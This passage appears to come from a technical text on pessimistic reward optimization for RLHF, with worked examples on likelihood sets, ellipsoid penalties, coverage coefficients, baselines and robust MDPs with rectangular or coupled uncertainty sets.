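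The two constructions are close relatives. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood of a linear reward is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_i)\,\big(z_i^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)\big)^2.$$

So a small likelihood set is nearly an ellipsoid, with a separate weight $\sigma'$ for each comparison. An evenly matched pair gets a weight of 0.25, and a pair where one response wins 95% of the time gets about 0.05, because we learn little from another win for the favourite. Zhu and colleagues' radius treats every comparison as if it had the smallest possible weight, $\gamma$, which keeps the proof simple but makes the set wider than necessary.

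### An example with one rarely compared response

In another example with three responses to one prompt, labellers compared A with B 400 times but C with B only four times. A won 240 of its comparisons and C won three. The fitted reward differences are the log-odds of winning, $\log(240/160) \approx 0.41$ for A over B and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for C over B.

For an evenly matched pair, each comparison contributes $\sigma'(0) = 1/4$ to the information about the difference. After $n$ comparisons the standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{n/4} = 2/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for A and B and 1.0 for C and B. (The actual results were lopsided, which makes the true standard errors slightly larger.) Write $a$ for A's reward minus B's and $c$ for C's reward minus B's. The usual 95% region for two parameters is then

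$$\left(\frac{a - 0.41}{0.1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c - 1.10}{1.0}\right)^2 \le 5.99.$$

This ellipse is ten times as long in C's direction as in A's. Under the quadratic approximation, the 5.99 corresponds to a slack of half that, about 3.0, for the likelihood set.

| | A minus B | C minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 400 | 4 |
| Fitted difference | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 1.0 |
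| Range in the ellipse | 0.16 to 0.65 | −1.35 to 3.55 |
| Range in the likelihood set | 0.16 to 0.66 | −1.5 to 5.2 |

For A, the two sets are nearly the same. For C, the likelihood set extends much higher, because three wins out of four don't rule out that C nearly always wins. With only four comparisons, the 95% level is a rough approximation in either case. Choosing the radius in practice is a separate problem.

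A policy that maximizes the fitted reward answers with C. But if B and C were equally good, C would win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. Relative to B, the lowest plausible reward is 0.16 for A and −1.35 for C, so the max-min criterion selects A if the policy must always give the same response. If the policy can randomize, the max-min policy over the ellipse answers with A about 96% of the time and with C about 4%, because no single reward in the ellipse is the worst case for both.

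### Why the objective needs a baseline

All the numbers in the example are differences from B because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. So if the likelihood set contains a reward function, it also contains every function in $\mathcal{G}$ obtained by adding a constant $k(x)$ to all the rewards for prompt $x$. The adversary could therefore lower all these rewards until it reached whatever bound $\mathcal{G}$ imposes.

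Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the reward of a baseline policy:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] \Big).$$

Both policies answer the same prompts, so $k(x)$ cancels. For a linear reward, the subtraction replaces the policy's average features $\bar\phi_\pi$ with $\bar\phi_\pi - v$, where $v$ is the average feature vector of the baseline. Ignoring the bound on the length of $\theta$, the worst case over the ellipsoid then has a closed form:

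$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta^\top (\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues show what can go wrong without $v$. Suppose two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information only about the second parameter, because the first feature is the same in both. With $v = 0$, the deduction for either response grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. With $v = (1,0)$, the norm for the first response is at most 1.

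The choice of baseline affects which policy has the best worst case, even though it doesn't affect which policy is best under any single reward. If the baseline in the example is C instead of B, the max-min policy answers with C, because C's improvement over itself is zero under every reward, while A and B could both be much worse than C. Requiring the three rewards to sum to zero, as statisticians often do, amounts to using the uniform policy as the baseline. Over the same ellipse, the max-min policy then answers with A about 65% of the time and with C about 35%. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that generated one side of the comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Both suggestions put the baseline where labellers have made many comparisons.

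### The guarantee

Write $D_r(\pi)$ for the improvement of $\pi$ over the baseline under reward $r$, and suppose that $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. Let $\pi_c$ be any other policy, the comparator. Then

$$D_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi_c).$$

The first step holds because $r^*$ is one of the rewards in the minimum, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies. Subtract both ends from $D_{r^*}(\pi_c)$. The baseline's own reward cancels on the left, which leaves

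$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; D_{r^*}(\pi_c) - \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi_c) \;\le\; \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi_c) - \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} D_r(\pi_c).$$

The right-hand side is the width of the set at the comparator, which is how much the comparator's improvement over the baseline can differ between plausible rewards. The max-min policy cannot fall short of the comparator by more than this width. The proof requires only that the set contains $r^*$, so it covers both constructions. It also holds with a KL penalty in the objective, since the penalty is the same under every reward, though the guarantee then compares penalized values.

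In the example, the width of the ellipse at A is 0.49, so the max-min policy is at most 0.49 worse than A. At C the width is 4.9, so the bound is too loose to be useful. If C really is better than B by 1.10, answering with A loses about 0.7 of reward relative to C. When the comparator is the baseline, the width is zero, so the max-min policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever $r^*$ is in the set.

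The bound does not depend on the width at $\hat\pi$. By contrast, if a policy is chosen to maximize the proxy reward $\hat r$, its shortfall against the comparator is at most the amount by which $\hat r$ underestimates the comparator plus the amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the chosen policy, both relative to the baseline. The second error is the more dangerous because maximizing the proxy tends to select policies that it overestimates. Bounding that error in advance would require enough data to pin down the reward of every policy the optimizer might select. The max-min objective requires this for only one good policy, since uncertainty about the others only lowers their worst case.

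### Coverage

Coverage connects the width to the data. For a candidate reward $r$ and two responses to the same prompt, let $e_r(x,y,y')$ be the true reward difference minus the difference under $r$. Zhan and colleagues measure how badly the data cover a comparator by

$$C(\pi_c) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_c,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

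The numerator is the error in the comparator's improvement, and the denominator is the typical error on the pairs that labellers saw. A large $C(\pi_c)$ means that some reward fits those pairs well but gives the wrong value for the comparator's improvement.

Every reward in the likelihood set predicts the labellers' choices on such pairs to within a mean squared error of order $\log(N_{\mathcal{G}}/\delta)/n$, where $N_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the bracket count. Turning errors in probability into errors in reward costs a factor of $\kappa$, one over the smallest slope of $\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

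$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; C(\pi_c)\;\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(N_{\mathcal{G}}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ grows quickly with the range of the rewards. It is about 9.5 if rewards range from 0 to 2 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5, and the wider range requires about 250 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This happens because when one response nearly always wins, even a large change in the reward difference barely changes the labels. The bound therefore helps show which factors matter, but it is nearly useless for planning how many labels to buy.

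With the recommended baseline, $C(\pi_c)$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio of the comparator's probability of a response to the data source's. If the largest ratio comes from a response that the comparator gives 40% of the time and the data source gives 0.4% of the time, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{100} = 10$. This bound is too loose to be useful for long texts, because a comparator that is twice as likely as the data source to produce each token has a ratio of $2^{100}$ after 100 tokens. The coefficient itself can be far smaller if $\mathcal{G}$ is restrictive. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that a version of it is at most $\|\bar\phi_{\pi_c} - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the same norm as in the ellipsoid's deduction.

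Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each token separately isn't enough. Their construction can be restated with answers of two sentences, each either formal or casual. Suppose every answer in the data has one of each, and each style appears in both positions across the data. One possible reward gives 1 point for each formal sentence and nothing for each casual one, and another does the reverse. Every recorded answer earns 1 point under both rewards, so labellers would choose at random in either case, and no number of comparisons could tell the two rewards apart. The best answer has two formal sentences under the first reward and two casual ones under the second, but neither answer appears in the data. Any policy falls short of the best by at least 1 point under one of the rewards.

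Zhu and colleagues also show that pessimism is nearly optimal in the worst case. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ across all linear problems in which the coverage norm of the best policy is at most $\Lambda$, and the max-min policy over the ellipsoid achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

### A case where maximizing the fitted reward fails

To determine whether ordinary reward maximization does worse or is just harder to analyse, Zhu and colleagues construct an instance with four responses and a linear reward with parameters $\theta^* = (-1,\, 0.1,\, 0.9)$. Labellers compare responses 1 and 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the remaining one. They never see response 4, which is the best.

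| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if the single label misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them determine the second parameter. The first parameter depends on the one comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is a full point better than response 2, but under Bradley-Terry the labeller picks response 2 with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood pushes the first parameter up as far as the bound on $\theta$ allows, which gives the fitted rewards in the last column for large $n$. The greedy policy then chooses response 1, which is a full point worse than response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't correct the first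 parameter, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 or higher as $n$ grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

If response 3 is the baseline and the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the worst case of response 1 is at most its true value of −0.9, and that of response 2 is at most −1.0. Response 3 has a worst case of exactly zero, so the max-min policy cannot choose response 1 or 2, however much the misleading label distorted the fit. The deduction for response 4 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because its features differ from response 3's in the same way as response 1's differ from response 2's. Zhu and colleagues bound the shortfall at order $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$.

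So the data cover a response that no labeller saw, but only because the reward is linear. If labellers liked the second feature only when combined with the first, response 4 would be no better than response 3, and we could not tell that from the comparisons.

### What the guarantees assume

Both constructions assume that the true reward belongs to the class of candidates. If it doesn't, more data can make things worse, because the set shrinks around the best-fitting wrong reward while its stated confidence level stays at 95%. The problem is worse for neural reward models whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave open how to remove it. The likelihood set avoids this difficulty because Zhan and colleagues' proof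 allows any class with a finite bracket count, but solving the max-min problem over it exactly is computationally hard in general.

The second assumption is that choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, or at least some known function of reward differences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function describes their preferences, so there is no $r^*$ for the set to contain. A 2024 analysis by Ye and others works with general preferences instead of a reward, but nobody knows how to implement its algorithm efficiently, according to *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

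The comparisons must also be independent. Suppose the 400 comparisons of A and B came from 20 people who each judged the pair 20 times and never changed their minds. The effective sample would be 20, and the standard error would be about 0.45 instead of 0.1. The 95% range for A's advantage would then include negative values, and the max-min policy might no longer prefer A to B. A milder version of this problem occurs when labellers rank several responses and engineers split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A ranking of four responses produces six pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted reward still converges, but the error bound shrinks with the number of rankings, not with the number of pairs.

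### Penalties in place of a set, and new comparisons

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the explicit sets are too hard to compute with for language models, so they use a penalty like the one in Xu, Kang and colleagues' method. The adversary then minimizes the sum of the policy's reward and the reward model's training loss. Zhan and colleagues had suggested the same kind of relaxation as a practical substitute for their set. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the penalized version keeps the main benefit. Its policy competes with any policy the data cover, with a shortfall that again shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

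Liu, Lu and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and one label marking the first as preferred to the second. The direct preference optimization loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two. A policy that gives the worst response half the time therefore minimizes the loss. The term they add rules out this policy because, in this example, it favors a high probability for the preferred response.

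In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty that resembles the ellipsoid's deduction but measures how atypical a response is of the reference policy. They train a reward model with a compressed internal representation and find that responses which exploit its errors lie far from the reference policy's responses in that representation. They penalize this distance, scaled by the covariance of the reference policy's responses, and present this as equivalent to a pessimistic objective. Zhu and colleagues' covariance instead comes from differences between compared responses. If a response is typical of the reference policy but no comparison bears on its reward, a penalty based on typicality would be small despite the uncertainty.

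The other way to deal with a long ellipsoid is to shorten it by collecting comparisons in the directions where it is longest. Zhu and colleagues suggested asking about the pair of responses with the largest $\|\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. In the example with A, B and C, that means a pair involving C. This rule can waste labels on responses that no sensible policy would give. *OPRIDE* (2026) narrows the search by first using the confidence set to find policies that perform well under a pessimistic estimate. It then requests a comparison between the two whose relative value varies most across the plausible rewards. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a confidence set of policies, instead of rewards, from demonstrations. The radius of that set shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations,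 which leaves less uncertainty for later preference queries to resolve.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) alternates between collecting comparisons and using the likelihood set to update the policy. Each round starts from the previous round's policy and finds a second, exploratory policy whose average features differ from the first's in the directions that past comparisons cover least. A labeller compares one response from each policy. The algorithm then rebuilds the likelihood set with the new label and computes the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous one. By the argument for baselines above, the new policy is at least as good as the old one whenever the set contains $r^*$.

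Over $K$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy is at most of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Jia also proves that no algorithm can improve on order $d\sqrt K$. Unlike the guarantees for a fixed dataset, this bound has no coverage coefficient, because the exploratory policy collects the missing comparisons, but it grows faster with the number of features. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is about 1.7 billion for 4,096 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before counting $\kappa^2$. Jia's proof still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a linear reward class that contains the true reward, so fresh comparisons can fix missing coverage but not a reward model that cannot represent what people want.

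## How the shape of the set determines the penalty

When the reward is linear and the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, a policy's worst-case value equals its value under the fitted reward minus a penalty, which is a norm. Other uncertainty sets have similar formulas, with a different penalty for each shape. The penalty determines which policies the worst-case objective discourages.

### The support function

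Take one prompt, and write the policy and the reward as vectors with one entry per response. The policy's expected reward is then the dot product $\pi \cdot r$. Write each reward in the set as $r = \hat r - e$, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of errors $e$. The worst-case value is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \pi\cdot r \;=\; \pi\cdot\hat r - h_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi), \qquad h_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \pi\cdot e.$$

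The function $h_{\mathcal{E}}$ is called the support function of $\mathcal{E}$ and measures how far the set of errors extends in the direction $\pi$. The formula also covers problems with several steps if the occupancy measure $d^\pi$ replaces $\pi$, because the expected total reward, $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, is also linear in the reward.

A support function is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. The worst case of a mixture of two policies is therefore at least as good as the average of their two worst cases, and often better, which is why max-min policies tend to randomize.

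The simplest sets are balls, which contain every error vector whose norm is at most the radius $\alpha$. The $L_p$ norm is $\|e\|_p = (\sum_i |e_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest $|e_i|$. Hölder's inequality gives $\pi\cdot e \le \|\pi\|_q\,\|e\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some error in the ball always attains this bound. So

$$h_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) = \alpha\,\|\pi\|_q.$$

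The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual, and $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are duals of each other.

### Three balls around the same scores

The proxy scores of A, B and C are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, as in the first example. The radius is 0.5, and there is no KL term, so only the shape of the set matters.

| Ball | Volume | Penalty | Best policy (A, B, C) | Its worst-case value |
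|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 1.00 | 0.5 for every policy | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| $L_2$ | 0.52 | $0.5\sqrt{\pi_A^2+\pi_B^2+\pi_C^2}$ | (0.65, 0.35, 0) | 0.56 |
| $L_1$ | 0.17 | 0.5 × the largest probability | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.65 |

In the $L_\infty$ ball, each score can be wrong by up to 0.5, regardless of the other errors. The adversary lowers all three scores by 0.5, so A still ranks highest.

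In the $L_2$ ball, the squared errors can sum to at most 0.25, and the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to the response's probability. If the policy always answers with A, the adversary lowers only A's reward, to 0.5. B's reward stays at 0.8, so moving some probability to B raises the worst-case expected reward. It is highest at about 65% A and 35% B, where both worst-case rewards are 0.56.

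In the $L_1$ ball, the absolute errors sum to at most 0.5, and the adversary lowers the expected reward most by putting all of that error on the most probable response. The policy therefore does best by choosing A and B with equal probability, so that no single response is the most probable.

The $L_\infty$ ball contains the other two and has six times the volume of the $L_1$ ball, yet it changes the policy least. It gives the lowest worst-case value, but it deducts the same amount from every policy, so it doesn't help choose between them. Preference data can't rule out such a uniform shift in reward, but subtracting a baseline's reward would cancel it.

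Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives the same numbers. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the swap is valid for any convex, closed and bounded set of rewards. The best worst-case value is then the lowest level to which the adversary can push the highest reward. Lowering every reward above a level $\lambda$ to $\lambda$ takes errors of $\hat r_i - \lambda$, and the adversary can do this as long as the norm of those errors is at most $\alpha$. In the $L_1$ ball, the adversary lowers A by 0.35 and B by 0.15, which adds up to the allowed 0.5 and leaves both at 0.65.

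By the same calculation, the policy answers only with A under all three shapes when the radius is below 0.2, because a smaller error cannot bring A's score down to B's. Just above 0.2, the $L_1$ policy jumps to an equal split between A and B, while the $L_2$ policy shifts gradually toward B. C gets no probability until the radius passes 1.0 for the $L_2$ ball and 1.4 for the $L_1$ ball.

### Spreading out is not the same as avoiding thin data

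These balls don't reflect which responses labellers rarely compared. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties discourage the policy from concentrating on any one response, and they penalize a response A equally whether it is well tested or untested. A set that makes the policy cautious about A in particular has to extend further in A's direction.

Suppose again that A's score could be wrong by 0.4, and B's and C's by 0.1 each. If the errors are independent of each other, the set is a box, the penalty is $0.4\pi_A + 0.1\pi_B + 0.1\pi_C$, and the best policy answers with B. Now make the same three numbers the half-axes of an ellipsoid:

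$$\left(\frac{e_A}{0.4}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_B}{0.1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_C}{0.1}\right)^2 \le 1, \qquad h_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) = \sqrt{0.16\,\pi_A^2 + 0.01\,\pi_B^2 + 0.01\,\pi_C^2}.$$

The best policy now answers with B 81% of the time and with A 19% of the time, and its worst-case value is 0.73 instead of 0.70. The ellipsoid allows the same largest error for each response as the box but leaves out the box's corners, including the one where the reward model overrates all three responses as much as possible. Leaving out that corner is reasonable if the errors come from separate small samples of labels, but less so if a single flaw, such as a preference for long answers, inflates all the scores together.

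### Robust Markov decision processes and rectangular sets

Much of the theory about the shape of uncertainty sets comes from problems with many steps. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the rewards, the transition probabilities or both lie in a given set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over that set.

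Most of this work concerns uncertain transitions. For a general uncertainty set, computing the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to randomize and remember its whole history. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits both results to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013).

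The usual way out is to restrict the set. Iyengar (2005) and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) studied adversaries that choose separately for each state and action, and Iyengar called the property that makes this work "rectangularity". In a rectangle, the choice of one coordinate doesn't limit the other. For rewards there are two versions:

$$\text{state-action-rectangular: } \mathcal{R} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{R}_{s,a}, \qquad \text{state-rectangular: } \mathcal{R} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{R}_{s}.$$

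In a state-rectangular set, the errors for different actions in one state can share a budget, but the errors in different states cannot. A set that isn't a product over states, such as a single $L_2$ ball around the whole table of rewards, is coupled.

Rectangular sets are convenient because they allow a robust version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it:

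$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\; \min_{r_s \in \mathcal{R}_s}\; \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_s(a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The equation can be solved by starting with any guess for $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. The adversary solves a separate problem in each state, so the answer is a true worst case only if the rewards it chooses combine into one reward function in the set, as they always do when the set is a product set.

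### What the Bellman equation does to a coupled set

For a coupled set, the equation still has a unique solution. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this solution is the optimal worst-case value for the smallest state-rectangular set that contains the original set, not for the original set itself. The rectangular set can be much larger. If the original is an $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ over 100 states, the adversary can put an error of length $\alpha$ in only one state at a time. The rectangular set allows an error of that length in all 100 states at once, for a total length of $10\alpha$.

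An example from Grand-Clément shows that this can lead to a worse policy as well as a lower estimate. The agent acts once, in one of two equally likely states. All the rewards depend on a single unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | $1-t$ | $-1$ |
| State 2 | $0$ | $2t-1$ |

Action 1 is clearly right in State 1. In State 2, the Bellman equation sets $t=0$, where Action 2 earns −1, and therefore yields Action 1. In State 1 it sets $t=1$, where Action 1 earns nothing. The resulting policy always takes Action 1 and has a worst-case value of 0.

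But $t$ can't be 0 and 1 at once. A policy that takes each action half the time in State 2 earns

$$\tfrac12(1-t) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2t-1) = \tfrac14$$

whatever $t$ is. Action 2 works as insurance, since it pays well exactly when State 1 pays badly. The Bellman equation misses this because it looks at each state alone.

Grand-Clément uses the example to show that the better policy has a drawback, because the right amount of insurance depends on how often each state occurs. If State 1 occurs 20% of the time instead of 50%, the best probability of choosing Action 2 in State 2 falls from 50% to 12.5%. With a convex state-rectangular set, by contrast, one policy is best for every starting distribution.

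When only the rewards are uncertain, the problem is tractable without rectangularity. A policy's value is linear in the reward once we know how often it visits each state-action pair, and Grand-Clément shows that a policy without memory is always enough. If the set is a finite list of reward functions, finding the best policy is a linear program. Uncertain transitions are harder because changing a transition in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. RLHF is the easier case, since its transitions are known and only its rewards are uncertain.

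### Penalties on how often a policy visits each state

Gadot and colleagues study the coupled case directly. Their set is a single $L_p$ ball of radius $\alpha$ around a table of nominal rewards, and they derive the adversary's choice in closed form. It lowers the reward of each state-action pair by

$$e(s,a) = \alpha\,\big(d^\pi(s,a)\,/\,\|d^\pi\|_q\big)^{q-1}.$$

For finite $p$ above 1, the adversary cuts the reward most where the policy goes most often. With $p=2$, the cut is proportional to visit frequency. Multiplying the cut by $d^\pi$ and summing gives a total penalty of $\alpha\|d^\pi\|_q$, in line with the support-function rule. Gadot and colleagues compare this with the penalties for the two kinds of rectangular set, where $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$.

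| Set of rewards | Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| State-action-rectangular | $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\alpha_{s,a}$ | Visiting pairs with a large radius |
| State-rectangular | $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\alpha_s\,\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_q$ | Concentrating on one action within a state |
| Coupled | $\alpha\,\lVert d^\pi\rVert_q$ | Concentrating on a few state-action pairs overall |

If all the radii in the first row are equal, the penalty is the same for every policy, as it was for the $L_\infty$ ball in the three-response example. The second row has a precedent in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), which showed that an MDP with a state-rectangular reward set is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a regularizer, and that the regularizer is a support function. Many engineers already add a regularizer that keeps the policy random,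 and this result identifies the reward errors it protects against.

Gadot and colleagues use policy gradients to find the best policy for a coupled set, rather than improving one state at a time, because a new action in one state changes the visit frequencies, and so the penalties, everywhere. Each iteration computes the worst-case reward for the current policy, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step. In the three-response example with the $L_2$ ball, for a policy that always answers with A, the worst-case rewards are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the step moves toward B. At an equal split they are about 0.65 and 0.45, so the step moves back toward A. The policy settles at 65% A and 35% B.

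For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that the gap to the best worst-case value after $k$ iterations is at most of order $1/k$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, the same as without robustness. The bound they quote for uncertain transitions is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. But their bound grows faster with the number of states and actions than the non-robust one. The proof excludes $p=1$ because the penalty then depends on the largest frequency, which has a kink wherever two frequencies tie for largest. In the three-response example, the best $L_1$ policy is at such a kink.

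### Tests on small tables and simulated robots

The first experiment in Gadot and colleagues' paper compares coupled and state-rectangular sets on randomly generated MDPs with 5 actions and 5, 10 or 15 states. Both methods were given the transitions and the nominal rewards. The state-rectangular method came from *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022). To test the policies, Gadot and colleagues drew 1,000 reward tables from a normal distribution centred on the nominal rewards, with correlated errors that neither method was given information about. They scored each policy by its average return on the worst 5% of those tables, and repeated this for a range of radii.

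The coupled set gave better worst-5% returns than the rectangular set, and its results depended less on the choice of radius. Its results varied less partly because both methods used the same number $\alpha$, but the rectangular method applied it to every state separately. With 10 states, the longest error in the rectangular set is about 3.2 times as long as the longest in the coupled set, so the same change in $\alpha$ has a larger effect. The paper lists only one random seed for this experiment.

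The second experiment used two simulated control tasks with continuous states and actions, so Gadot and colleagues had to estimate the visit frequencies with a learned function. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. In Ant, a four-legged robot must move forward. They added a penalty to the reward in each task. The penalty applied only when the car's acceleration or the robot's sideways position was within a certain range. They trained with the range set to 1 and tested with ranges from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot, using 10 random seeds.

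Gadot and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with domain randomization, which trains on many altered versions of the reward. When the test range was far from the training range, their method did better than both, although it had not trained on altered rewards. It also beat plain PPO when the reward had not changed, a gain that robustness to a changed reward can't explain. They point to earlier evidence that regularization can improve average performance by itself. The altered rewards differed from the original in a single parameter chosen by hand. None of the tests involved a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so they don't show whether the penalty would prevent overoptimization.

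### From states and actions to prompts and responses

In this framework, a language model's task is a single-step episode in which the prompt $x$ is the state and the complete response $y$ is the action. If prompt $x$ arrives with frequency $\rho(x)$, the occupancy measure is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. We could also treat each token as an action, but reward models usually score complete responses, so it is natural to let the adversary choose the errors in those scores.

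The same three penalties apply in RLHF. A state-action-rectangular set gives each response its own deduction, $\alpha(x,y)$, like the uncertainty penalties many methods subtract from the proxy score. A state-rectangular set has a separate budget for each prompt, and a coupled set has one budget for all prompts.

The plain $L_2$ norm doesn't carry over well because it counts every possible text as a separate coordinate. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over a million responses. Then $\|\pi\|_2$ is 0.001, and a radius of 0.5 produces a penalty of only 0.0005. If a reward model overrates each of those responses by 0.4, the error vector has length 400 and is far outside the ball. A ball large enough to include it would give any policy that always produces the same response a worst-case reward at least 400 points below its proxy score.

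A sensible norm for text therefore has to either treat errors on many similar responses as a single error or weight each error by how likely the response is. The ellipsoid for linear rewards takes the first approach by measuring errors in feature space. The second approach, with squared errors weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, leads to a chi-squared penalty. Gadot and colleagues extend their formulas to weighted norms, but warn that if a response has zero weight, the adversary can lower its reward without limit, so any policy that ever gives that response has a worst-case value of minus infinity.

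### One budget for all prompts

Suppose there are two prompts, each with three candidate responses, A, B and C, scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and 90% of users send the first prompt. With a separate $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 for each prompt, the best policy gives A 65% of the time on both. With a single $L_2$ ball of the same radius around all six rewards, the best policy still gives A 65% of the time on the common prompt, but always gives A on the rare one. The adversary gains little from errors that few users encounter, so it lowers A's reward on the rare prompt by only 0.07, which leaves A above B.

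An unweighted shared budget makes the policy more conservative on common prompts than on rare ones. The reverse is often better, because labellers have usually compared fewer responses to rare prompts.

Sets built from data avoid this problem, and they are often coupled as well. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that statistically optimal sets often fail to be rectangular. The ellipsoid for linear rewards is an example, because one parameter vector $\theta$ determines the rewards for every prompt. Let $u_x$ be the difference between the policy's and the baseline's average features on prompt $x$. The penalty over all prompts is proportional to the first expression below. If the adversary could choose a different $\theta$ for each prompt, it would be proportional to the second:

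$$\Big\|\sum_x \rho(x)\,u_x\Big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} \;\le\; \sum_x \rho(x)\,\big\|u_x\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

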